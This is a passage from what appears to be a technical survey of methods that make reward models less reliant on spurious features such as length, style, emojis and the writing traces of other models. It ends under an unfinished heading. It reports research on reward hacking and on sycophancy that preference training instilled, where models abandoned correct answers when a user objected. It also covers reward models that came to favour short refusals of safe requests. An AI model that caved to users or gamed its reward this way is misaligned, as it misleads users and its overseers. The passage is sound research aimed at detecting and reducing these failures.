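In the most informative test, Moya and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose the better of two invented hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities, but not on seven other attributes, including its street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby. In the training data, better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff. The team then tested the model on hotels with these correlations kept, removed or reversed.

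They also compared two kinds of tie, both made by pairing hotels of nearly equal value and assigning labels at random. In an informative tie, one hotel had the most attractive spurious attributes and the other had the least attractive. In a non-informative tie, the spurious attributes followed the hotels' value, so these attributes hardly differed between the two hotels.

| Training data | Accuracy, same correlations | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
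|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The non-informative ties are a useful control because they add the same number of pairs. When the correlations are reversed, they produce a gain of 13 points, and ties with larger spurious differences gain 10 points more than that. When the correlations are removed, the two kinds of tie perform almost equally well. This supports the predicted role of spurious differences in the reversed test, but much of the benefit came from ties with little spurious difference. Moya and colleagues attribute that part to weak regularisation from the random labels and the small differences in value.

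If the model had stopped using the spurious attributes completely, its accuracy would be the same in all three columns. With informative ties it ranges from 83% to 92%, so some reliance probably remains. The model does better with reversed correlations than with none, possibly because hotels of similar value still have similar spurious attributes under the reversal, so a small spurious weight rarely changes their order. Random attributes can differ greatly between two such hotels and change the ranking.

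In a separate set of runs with 5,000 ordinary pairs, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from 64% to about 75% when just 10% of the data were ties, and to 86% when half were. Results also varied less between runs as the share of ties grew.

The neural-network simulation from the earlier section gives similar evidence for a separately trained reward model. Making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%, although ties made little difference when the training set was small. Moya and colleagues also measured how much more accurate the network was when the spurious features pointed to the better response than when they pointed to the worse one. Ties reduced this gap from about 70 percentage points to 45, so the network still relied heavily on those features.

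### Choosing the most useful ties

Reliable ties take work to make and check, and many have no effect on training because the model already gives both responses the same score, which makes the gradient zero. *Selective Tie Learning* examines which ties to choose when the developer can use only a few hundred from a larger pool.

The method first trains a model on the ordinary preferences alone. Let $E$ be the mean squared contribution of the spurious features to that model's margins. Imagine adding one tie with a small weight and retraining. For a linear reward, the resulting fall in $E$ is approximately proportional to

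$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j\big\rangle,$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs and $m_j$ and $d_j$ are the margin and the spurious difference of tie $j$. The $\tanh$ term is the force of the tie. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary preferences resist a change in the spurious weights, once training has readjusted the base weights. The angle brackets measure whether the resulting movement reduces the spurious contribution. For some ties it does the opposite, because reducing the weight on one spurious feature can increase the weight on another.

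These influences approximately add up, so the best 500 ties are roughly the 500 with the largest $A_j$. In a linear simulation, when the team added single ties and retrained, the predicted changes were off by about 4% and had the right direction for 99.8% of the ties. The approximation becomes less reliable when the developer adds many ties at once, because two similar ties correct the same error.

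Calculating $A_j$ for a language model takes a lot of compute. Choosing the ties with the largest absolute margins takes less. A large margin means a stronger force and suggests that the responses differ in the features the model relies on most. If the spurious differences in the pool follow a Gaussian distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the training data, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.2.

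*Selective Tie Learning* tests both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task again uses hotels, but with a different set-up, and accuracy without ties is only 30.5% when the correlations are reversed. For the other task, the team inserted blue diamond emojis into real responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Safe responses usually received more diamonds in training and fewer in the reversed test. The team made each tie by removing every diamond from a safe response without changing its wording.

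| 500 ties | Hotels, accuracy under reversal | Emojis, accuracy under reversal | Hotels, mean squared margin on held-out ties | Emojis, mean squared margin on held-out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% | 5.12 | 5.15 |
| Chosen by margin | 92.1% | 68.4% | 1.38 | 2.05 |

Choosing ties by margin did about as well as the more demanding rule on hotels and better on emojis. On both tasks, 500 ties chosen by margin beat 750 chosen at random. A model that had learned the opposite shortcut could also become more accurate when the correlations were reversed, so the team also tested with the correlations removed. Choosing by margin still gave higher accuracy, with 92.9% against 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% against 77.5% on emojis.

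Training on ties reduced the violation but did not eliminate it. On hotels, the typical margin between two equal responses, based on the mean squared margin, fell from 5.2 without ties to 1.2 with the 500 chosen ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 1.2 gives a predicted preference of about 0.77, where the principle requires 0.50. Using all 2,000 ties reduced the typical margin to 0.7, or a preference of about 0.67. The model trained on all 2,000 ranked 95.3% of the reversed hotel pairs correctly, so a model can be highly accurate and still clearly violate the principle.

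Accuracy can improve while the margins on ties get worse. The results above come from models that the team trained from the start on ordinary pairs and ties together. When they instead continued training the finished model with all 2,000 hotel ties, its accuracy without the correlations rose to 86.9%, but its mean squared margin on held-out ties also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. Longer training may have enlarged all the margins, including the legitimate ones, and comparing the margins on ties with the quality margins would show whether it did. Without that comparison, retraining from the start is the safer choice when there are many ties. With only 100 hotel ties, continued training gave higher accuracy under reversal than retraining did, 67.3% against 55.9%.

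Choosing by margin has a weakness that these experiments could not reveal, because every tie in them was equal by construction. When people judge which pairs are ties, a large margin may reflect a real difference in quality that they missed. Suppose 5% of a pool consists of such false ties, whose margins have a standard deviation of 2, while the margins of the true ties have a standard deviation of 0.5. If both groups are Gaussian with a mean of zero, about a third of the top tenth by margin will be false ties. Training on them would teach the model to ignore real differences. The developer can have careful reviewers check the chosen ties before training, since a few hundred pairs is few enough to read.

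### How far the results carry over

These experiments show that ties can work when the developer controls the spurious feature. They are weaker evidence for features such as length or flattery, which are harder to change without also changing the content. The emoji task comes closest to real data, but the team kept only pairs with a clear safety verdict and inserted the spurious feature themselves. Reducing reliance on that feature also lowered accuracy on data like the training data, from 96.1% to 92.6% with all 2,000 ties, because the emojis helped predict the labels there.

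The results may also depend on model size. *Selective Tie Learning* repeats both tasks on Qwen3-4B, a model from another family with about three times as many parameters. With 500 hotel ties, choosing by margin gave 62.6% under reversal, against 27.2% for random choice, and on emojis the figures were 71.1% and 63.4%. Choosing by margin therefore still beat random choice, but the full pool of hotel ties brought Qwen only to about 82%, compared with 95% for Llama. These results come from a single run, so the gap between the two models may be partly chance. Both language-model studies also trained policies with direct preference optimisation and measured the implicit reward, so at this scale the evidence about separate reward models is indirect, although they use the same loss.

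### Giving ties their own probability

Choosing the winner of a tied pair by coin toss makes the pair fit the Bradley-Terry model, which allows only a winner and a loser. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the model in 1967 to include ties as a third outcome, and Roger Davidson proposed an alternative extension in 1970. To use either extension in direct preference optimisation, the developer replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with the extended one and takes $m$ to be the margin of the implicit reward.

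Rao and Kupper's model has a threshold $\tau$, which a difference must overcome before a judge reports it:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\tau), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-m-\tau), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}).$$

With $\tau = 1$, two equal responses tie 46% of the time. If one response leads by 1, it wins 50% of the time, ties 38% and loses 12%. Davidson's model instead uses a parameter $\nu$ that sets how common ties are:

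$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{m/2} + e^{-m/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{win}) = \frac{e^{m/2}}{e^{m/2} + e^{-m/2} + \nu}.$$

For exact ties, all three approaches teach the model the same thing. In both extensions a tie is most probable at a margin of zero, so a loss of $-\log P(\text{tie})$ pushes the margin there. The derivative of that loss with respect to the margin is

$$\sigma(m-\tau) - \sigma(-m-\tau) \quad\text{(Rao-Kupper)}, \qquad \frac{\sinh(m/2)}{2\cosh(m/2)+\nu} \quad\text{(Davidson)}.$$

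As $\nu$ approaches zero, the force from Davidson's loss approaches $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$, the force that a tie exerts under random labels. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the force from Rao and Kupper's loss approaches twice that. The base weights again have no effect on the margin of an exact tie, so neither loss changes them directly.

The approaches differ on near-ties. Suppose one response is better by 0.4 and a judge calls the pair a tie. A coin toss gives each response a 50% chance of winning, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives the better one 60%, so the coin toss pulls the base weights down a little. In Rao and Kupper's model with $\tau = 1$, a tie verdict pulls the margin towards zero harder, with a force of 0.16 compared with 0.10 for the coin toss. But under this model, judges choose the better response in such a pair 35% of the time and the worse one only 20% of the time, and those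 verdicts together push the margin back up. If judges follow the model and the developer keeps all their verdicts, the forces cancel and the correct weights remain the best fit.

In Davidson's model, the developer can discard the ties without introducing a bias. Among the remaining pairs, the probability of a win is $e^{m/2}/(e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2})$, which equals $\sigma(m)$, the Bradley-Terry formula. Keeping the ties only makes the estimates more precise. But under Rao and Kupper's model, discarding ties makes judges look more decisive than they are. With $\tau = 1$ and a lead of 1, the better response wins 81% of the decided pairs, compared with 73% under Bradley-Terry.

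These models suit data in which judges could answer "about the same" on every pair. They are less suitable when the developer adds constructed ties to old data in which judges had to pick a winner. The number of ties then depends on how many the developer made, so a fitted $\tau$ or $\nu$ no longer describes the judges. Random labels avoid this problem because they need no extra parameter.

Modelling the judges accurately also doesn't remove their biases. If judges give the base and spurious features equal weight, their ties will depend on both, and a correctly specified tie model will recover those equal weights. To train a reward that doesn't depend on the spurious feature, the developer needs ties that the same judges did not select, such as edited pairs that differ only in that feature.

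## Rewriting responses to separate relevant from spurious features

Few pairs in ordinary preference data match in every base feature or differ in exactly one. Developers can make such pairs by moving responses to other prompts or by having a language model rewrite the responses.

### Recombining responses across prompts

*RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), describes an early method that doesn't rewrite responses. It separates how well a response fits its prompt from what the paper calls artifacts, which are features a reader could detect without seeing the prompt, such as length, bold type and stock phrases. To stop artifacts from predicting the labels, the method combines prompts with responses to other prompts and labels each pair of responses by three rules. If both responses belong to the prompt, the human label stands. If only one does, it is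 preferred. If neither does, the pair is a tie.

If a prompt asks when tax returns are due, a short answer is labelled better than a long, neatly formatted lasagne recipe, and the recipe is labelled as tied with an explanation of a Python error. Because responses are recombined at random, the off-topic response is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the on-topic one, so length does not predict these labels. The same is true of artifacts that nobody has thought to list.

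The method also treats some relevant features as artifacts. A reader can spot a false statement in a recipe without seeing the prompt, but the method labels that recipe and an accurate one as tied when both are paired with the tax question. These ties do no harm if the model learns to ignore accuracy only when the response is off topic, but they could also teach it to give accuracy less weight in general.

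Recombination produces 14 extra examples for each original pair, but most are too easy for a model to learn much from. The team ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from about 700,000 examples to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2% overall and from 51.5% to 65.6% on the harder conversations, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. With best-of-64, the average response shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the recombination effective.

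Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on the original and recombined pairs together removes any causal influence of artifacts on the label. Their argument holds only for the recombined pairs. The training data still includes the original pairs, and the preferred response is the longer one in around 60% of them. A network that can detect when both responses are on topic could still reward length in those cases. The evidence suggests that the method reduces the influence of artifacts rather than removing it. When the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses, best-of-N selection favored the phrase less with the new model than with the ordinary one.

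### Crome

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present a method called Crome. It first asks a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which attributes make an answer good, such as factuality or relevance. The language model then rewrites existing answers one attribute at a time, improving those that are weak on the attribute and degrading those that are strong on it, while changing as little else as it can. Each original answer is paired with its rewrite, and the version that is better on the attribute is labeled as preferred.

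Crome doesn't use a list of spurious features. To make neutral pairs, it moves two answers, original or rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. It then discards the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence. The final reward model trains on the remaining pairs and the original data, using the usual loss for preferences and the tie loss from the previous section.

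For example, a user asks why we always see the same side of the Moon, and the original answer is "The Moon turns on its axis once in every orbit of the Earth, so the same side always faces us." A degraded version replaces the first part with "The Moon never turns on its axis". A neutral version splits the original into two bullet points without changing its claims.

Suppose the reward model gives correctness a weight of 0.5 and bullet points a weight of 1, so it scores a wrong answer with bullet points 0.5 higher than a correct one without them. We train it for one step of size 1 on two pairs. The first pair contains the original, which is correct, and the degraded version, which is wrong. The original scores 0.5 higher, and the loss raises the correctness weight by 0.38. The bullet-point weight does not change, because neither answer has bullet points. The second pair contains the original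 and the neutral version, which adds bullet points and scores 1 higher. This pair is labeled a tie, so the loss lowers the bullet-point weight by 0.23 and does not change the correctness weight. The weights are now 0.88 for correctness and 0.77 for bullet points, so the correct answer without bullet points scores 0.11 higher than the wrong answer with them. A step on either pair alone would have left the wrong answer with the higher score.

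Only the neutral pair directly enforces supervenience, while the degraded pair gives the model something to value.

Crome would make a tie from this example by pairing the original and degraded answers with an unrelated question, such as one about boiling pasta, where being right about the Moon doesn't make an answer better. The tie also corrects side effects of the rewriting. If the degraded answer were also shorter, training on the pair under the Moon question would teach the reward model to favor length as well as correctness, and training on the tie would reduce the weight on length again.

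### What Crome's theory assumes

Srivastava and colleagues prove a result about an idealised version of the upgraded and degraded pairs. They assume that every attribute is either present or absent, and that the true reward depends on only a few terms, each a relevant attribute or a product of two relevant attributes. Each rewrite flips exactly one relevant attribute. This does not change the spurious attributes, because they may influence relevant ones but not the reverse. The learner is a linear regression on both relevant and spurious attributes, with a limit on the total size of its coefficients.

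With $k$ relevant attributes, $\ell$ spurious ones and $m$ rewritten examples, the error in the learned coefficients is, up to constants, at most about

$$T\left(\frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right),$$

where $T$ is the total size of the true coefficients outside the largest few, their number being proportional to $k$. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm. With 10 relevant attributes and 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.026 for a thousand spurious attributes and 0.037 for a million. Doubling the number of examples brings it back to 0.026. The term $1/k$ does not shrink with more data, so unless $T$ is zero, the bound allows some error however many examples there are.

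This is encouraging for a developer who can't list the spurious features, but it assumes that the rewrites leave those features unchanged. In the paper's own example, length is a spurious feature that can change along with clarity, which breaks this assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover neutral pairs or neural networks, so the evidence for the full method comes from its experiments.

### Gains and ablations

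The team trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested them on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, on RewardBench, and on a reconstruction of reWordBench, Wu and colleagues' test set of rewrites. The team made the reconstruction themselves because the original was not public. The table gives accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Training method | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
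|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome does slightly worse on data like its training data and better everywhere else, as we would expect if it relies less on shortcuts that work only in the training data. Most of its lead over RRM on RewardBench comes from safety, where it scores 84.1% against 73.1%. It scores lower than RRM on the harder conversations, at 65.8% against 69.2%. In best-of-32 selection on harmful prompts, Crome had a small advantage, with attacks succeeding 39.4% of the time, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the ordinary model.

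Some of the improvement could come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from the design of the pairs. To check this, the team used a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B, to name the attributes and write the answers. With Gemma, a variant of the reward model that reads both responses together scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 87.8% with Gemini and 82.5% for RRM. Using the weaker model reduced the lead over RRM by about half.

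The team also varied the neutral pairs, and the Crome variant without any, which used only upgraded and degraded answers, performed worst. Neutral pairs that placed answers under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best neutral pairs came from rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. Srivastava and colleagues consider simple paraphrases less reliable because they can accidentally change the content, and their style changes may not resemble the differences among real responses.

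In RRM, by contrast, ties made little difference. A policy trained with DPO on RRM's judgements had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% with ties and 51.7% without, and on another benchmark it did slightly better without them. One plausible reason is that RRM's ties pair responses on unrelated subjects, while many of Crome's pair two versions of one answer that differ mainly in the features the rewriting changed.

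### Changing length and keeping the content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) sort responses into five length bins and treat responses in the same bin as equally long. They then rewrite responses to make content-fixed variants, which change the length but keep the meaning, and length-fixed variants, which change the meaning but stay in the same bin. A classifier checks whether the content changed.

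The content-fixed variants help find biased pairs. Suppose the reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. The method generates versions of A at B's length and versions of B at A's length, and compares each version with the other original response. If the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, the pair counts as length-biased. The method then adds the reversed comparisons to the training data, for example with B beating the shortened A. It also adds length-fixed pairs in which an original response beats a version with worse content.

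An editor can shorten a response only so far without removing substance. If a 200-word answer contains 60 words of filler, cutting it to 140 words can leave the substance intact, but cutting it to 100 removes 40 words of substance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that length and content are entangled in natural responses, and their shortening edits, such as deleting filler and repeated sentences, aim to avoid this loss. Language models are also imprecise at editing for length. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* reports that fine-tuned language models consistently struggle to follow explicit length instructions.

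If shortening response A removes what made it better than response B, the reward model is right to switch its preference to B. But the method would attribute the switch to length bias and conclude that B was better than the original A. The corrected label also comes from the same reward model that is being tested for bias. That label is reliable only if the model's preference between responses of equal length reflects their content, which may not hold if the model also rewards bullet points.

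According to their abstract, the method reduces length bias and makes the trained policy more concise. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that the length-controlled accuracy test includes only pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect overcorrection. Overcorrection is a risk. Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier attempts to remove length bias lowered accuracy by ignoring the legitimate influence of length on preferences.

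### Reweighting existing pairs

Another approach reweights the existing training pairs without changing their text. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied this method, called patterning, to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 preference pairs. They defined the bias using the style comparisons in *RM-Bench*, which are labeled Easy when the correct response is more elaborate than the incorrect one and Hard when it is less elaborate. To make the model rely less on style, they looked for weights that would raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones.

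They needed to know how giving a training pair more weight would change the loss on each set of comparisons. Retraining once for every pair would be far too expensive. Instead, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained network that still fit the training data well. If the copies with a lower loss on some training pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on Hard. The estimated effect, which they call a susceptibility, is

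$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on a benchmark split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled networks. Pair $j$ then gets the weight $1+\alpha s_j$. The numbers $s_j$ are the smallest changes, measured by their sum of squares, that should produce the target shift, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When a weight came out negative, as it did for 5.3% of the pairs, the team swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. They then retrained the model from the start.

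| *RM-Bench* category | Easy, before and after | Matched styles, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5%, 65.5% | 73.2%, 74.3% | 29.9%, 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0%, 73.2% | 52.2%, 52.9% | 29.1%, 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7%, 77.3% | 60.6%, 58.4% | 21.4%, 35.2% |
| Safe requests | 96.3%, 52.2% | 92.2%, 75.4% | 74.9%, 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6%, 73.6% | 70.6%, 69.1% | 42.4%, 56.6% |

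Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points, with almost no change in the average over all three columns. In chat, Easy and Hard now match, so the overall preference for elaborate responses is gone. Both are still about 8 points below the matched comparisons, which suggests that style still affects some choices. Patterning had almost no effect on code. On safe requests, which a model should answer, it reversed the bias, so the reward model is now most accurate when the correct response is the plainer one.

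Because every weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause of the reversal. They found 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a response at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them, which trained the model to prefer some of the refusals. When the team reset these weights to 1, accuracy on safe requests in Easy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points.

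A more detailed target, with separate goals for each category, also avoided most of the damage to safe requests. It raised accuracy on Hard by 10.2 points but swapped 18% of the labels. It also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The simpler target's weights worked well on other sizes of Gemma 2, adding 16.0 points on Hard for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B model, but added only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights avoids repeating a calculation that took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

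The results probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the team used *RM-Bench* both to define the target and to measure the improvement. The team also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. Patterning also needs a benchmark that exposes the bias, and it can only redistribute weight among pairs already in the dataset.

### Traces of the model that wrote the data

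Machine-written text has its own style, and training can turn that style into a new spurious feature. Suppose that, for some prompt, one language model C writes every preferred response and another model R writes every rejected one. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that each model would write response $y$. Given two responses, one from each model, the probability that C wrote the first is

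$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$ as the reward. The reward that best fits such data therefore measures how much more a response resembles C's writing than R's. It measures quality only to the extent that the two models differ in quality.

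In the length-fixed pairs of Kim and colleagues, the original response always beats the rewritten one, so a reward model could get these pairs right by penalising the rewriter's style. Crome is better balanced because the rewritten response wins after an upgrade and loses after a degradation. But its filter discards many pairs, so a developer should check how often the rewritten response wins in those that remain.

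Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that such data can transfer more than style. They asked models factual questions, had a simulated user reject the correct answer, and measured how often the models switched to a wrong one. In OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation. In nearly half of the preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to the user 22.5 times as often.

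An auditor who read the preference pairs would conclude that they discouraged sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the team found none in which a model wrongly gave in to a user's objection. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time.

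Swapping the labels gives the clearest evidence that the source of the responses matters. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on the same texts with Qwen3-0.6B's responses preferred produced 0.6%. Across 15 other pairs of models and two mixed datasets, the logarithm of the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the responses explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy, so much of the increase comes from the contrast between the two models.

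Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs with a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but sycophancy did not fall. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. It can be more concentrated in other datasets. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, another preference dataset, and these made several models more sycophantic than a random selection did.

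Preference training does not always have this effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at each stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy was present before preference training, which often added little. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the responses people preferred in human preference data were slightly more validating on average, but that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. These results are compatible with those of Blank and colleagues if the effect depends on which models generated the two responses. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy fell slightly during preference training for Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a mixed pool of models, but more than doubled when they regenerated the responses with the two Qwen models.

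These experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one kind of question, and training methods that have no separate reward model. The log-ratio argument also applies to a separate reward model, but nobody has shown that one trained on such pairs would favour sycophantic answers.

Blank and colleagues recommend drawing preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. With rewritten pairs, a developer can go further and have one language model both reword the original and write the degraded version. Both responses then come from the same model, although the instruction to make an answer worse may leave its own traces in the text. The developer needs test pairs written by people or by a different model to detect these traces.

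## Adding a penalty to the training loss

Ties and rewritten pairs change the data that a reward model learns from. A developer can instead keep the data unchanged and add a penalty to the loss that grows when the reward depends on a spurious feature. Training then minimises the usual preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. It is hard to find a penalty that developers can compute from ordinary preference data and that does not penalise a good reward.

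### Counterfactual invariance

A reward is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature, with everything else held fixed, never changes the score. Write $T$ for the prompt and response together, $Z$ for the feature, and $T(z)$ for the text we would have seen if the feature had had the value $z$. The condition, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, state it, is

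$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

This is the supervenience principle with the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence as its base. The meaning of "everything else held fixed" affects what an invariant reward can credit. If a tighter word limit would have made the writer skip two steps of a proof, the shorter $T(z)$ lacks those steps, and an invariant reward can't give credit for them. An editor who shortens the proof but keeps every step makes a narrower change, so a developer who wants completeness to count should define invariance by the editor's change.

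We cannot compute from ordinary data whether a reward is invariant to a feature such as length, because each response appears at only one length. The score of a 100-word answer does not tell us what its 50-word version would have scored, and Wang and colleagues consider such versions very hard to create. They instead penalise the statistical dependence between the reward and the feature, which can be estimated from the data. Independence is necessary for invariance if the part of the text that length does not influence is also statistically independent of length, because an invariant reward uses only that part.

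Penalizing statistical dependence between score and length is not sufficient to stop length from affecting the score. Suppose a reward model gives long answers 1 and short answers 0 on coding questions, and does the reverse on cooking questions. If both kinds of question are equally common and half the answers to each are long, then half of all long answers score 1, as do half of all short answers. The score is therefore independent of length, and the penalty is zero. Yet switching any single answer between long and short changes its score by 1, so the mean squared margin on matched pairs, which differ only in length, is 1.

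### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

To measure dependence, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into bins by the value of the feature, for example by length, and compare the distributions of scores in the bins. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that says how similar two scores are. For scores $a, a'$ drawn from one bin and $b, b'$ from another,

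$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathrm{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathrm{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}[k(a,b)].$$

The maximum mean discrepancy between the scores of long and short answers is zero when the two distributions are the same and, with a common kernel such as $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, only then. With this kernel, the squared discrepancy is 0.79 if every long answer scores 1 and every short one 0, and 0.01 if the gap is only 0.1. It also captures differences that correlation misses. If short answers all score 0 and long ones score 1 or −1 equally often, length and score are uncorrelated, but the squared discrepancy is 0.35.

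The full loss adds up the discrepancies over all pairs of bins:

$$-\mathrm{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(p_m, p_{m'}),$$

where $p_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. Wang and colleagues also describe the penalty for the model's internal representation of the text. The number of bins is a compromise. With few bins, the reward can rise with length inside each bin at no cost. With many, each bin holds few responses and the comparison is noisy. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bins for length, and a batch of 128 preference pairs would put only about nine responses in each of 30 equal bins.

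The developer must know the feature in advance and be able to measure it in every training response. Length is trivial to measure, but demographic groups are harder. Wang and colleagues identify them by keywords, and their list for age includes "old", so plain keyword matching would also flag a question about an old car.

### Conditional or unconditional

The penalty above compares all long responses with all short ones. Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which compares long and short responses separately among the preferred and the rejected. The right version depends on how the data were generated. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues worked out this dependence for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification* (2021).

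If readers label texts after reading them, and the feature is linked to the label only through some outside cause, an invariant score is independent of the feature overall, so the unconditional penalty fits. The penalty should be conditional if the label came first and shaped the text, as when a developer asks a strong model for the preferred response and a weak one for the rejected response. In that case, both the feature and the qualities that make a text good are correlated with the label, so an invariant score is independent of the feature only among texts with the same label. The conditional penalty also fits when readers label the texts but the selection of texts created the link, provided that the parts of the text that the feature influences do not affect the label.

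The wrong choice can penalize even an ideal reward. Suppose half the answers are long. Careful writers write more and make fewer mistakes, so 80% of the long answers are correct but only 40% of the short ones. The ideal reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is invariant to length, yet its average is 0.8 on long answers and 0.4 on short ones, so the unconditional squared discrepancy is $0.4^2 \times 0.79 = 0.126$.

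Training can lower this figure in two ways, both harmful:

| Reward | Correct answer, long | Correct answer, short | Wrong answer, long | Wrong answer, short | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Deducts 0.4 for length | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Shrinks the gap between right and wrong | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |

The second reward violates the principle because it gives two correct answers different scores, yet the penalty is far lower for it than for the ideal reward. The third follows the principle but loses about three-quarters of the difference in score between right and wrong answers. Comparing only answers of equal quality fixes this. The ideal reward then has a discrepancy of zero, while the reward that deducts for length has a discrepancy of 0.15 among correct answers and the same among wrong ones.

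Splitting responses into preferred and rejected is only a rough substitute for grouping them by quality. In the example, suppose each pair contains two random answers, a correct answer always beats a wrong one, and the other pairs are decided at random. Among preferred answers, 93% of the long ones and 70% of the short ones are correct. Among rejected answers, 60% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones are correct. The conditional penalty on the ideal reward is therefore about two-thirds of the unconditional penalty, whereas grouping by correctness would make it zero. A developer who believes that longer answers in the data tend to be better should grade the responses individually and condition on the grade.

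### Results on four biases

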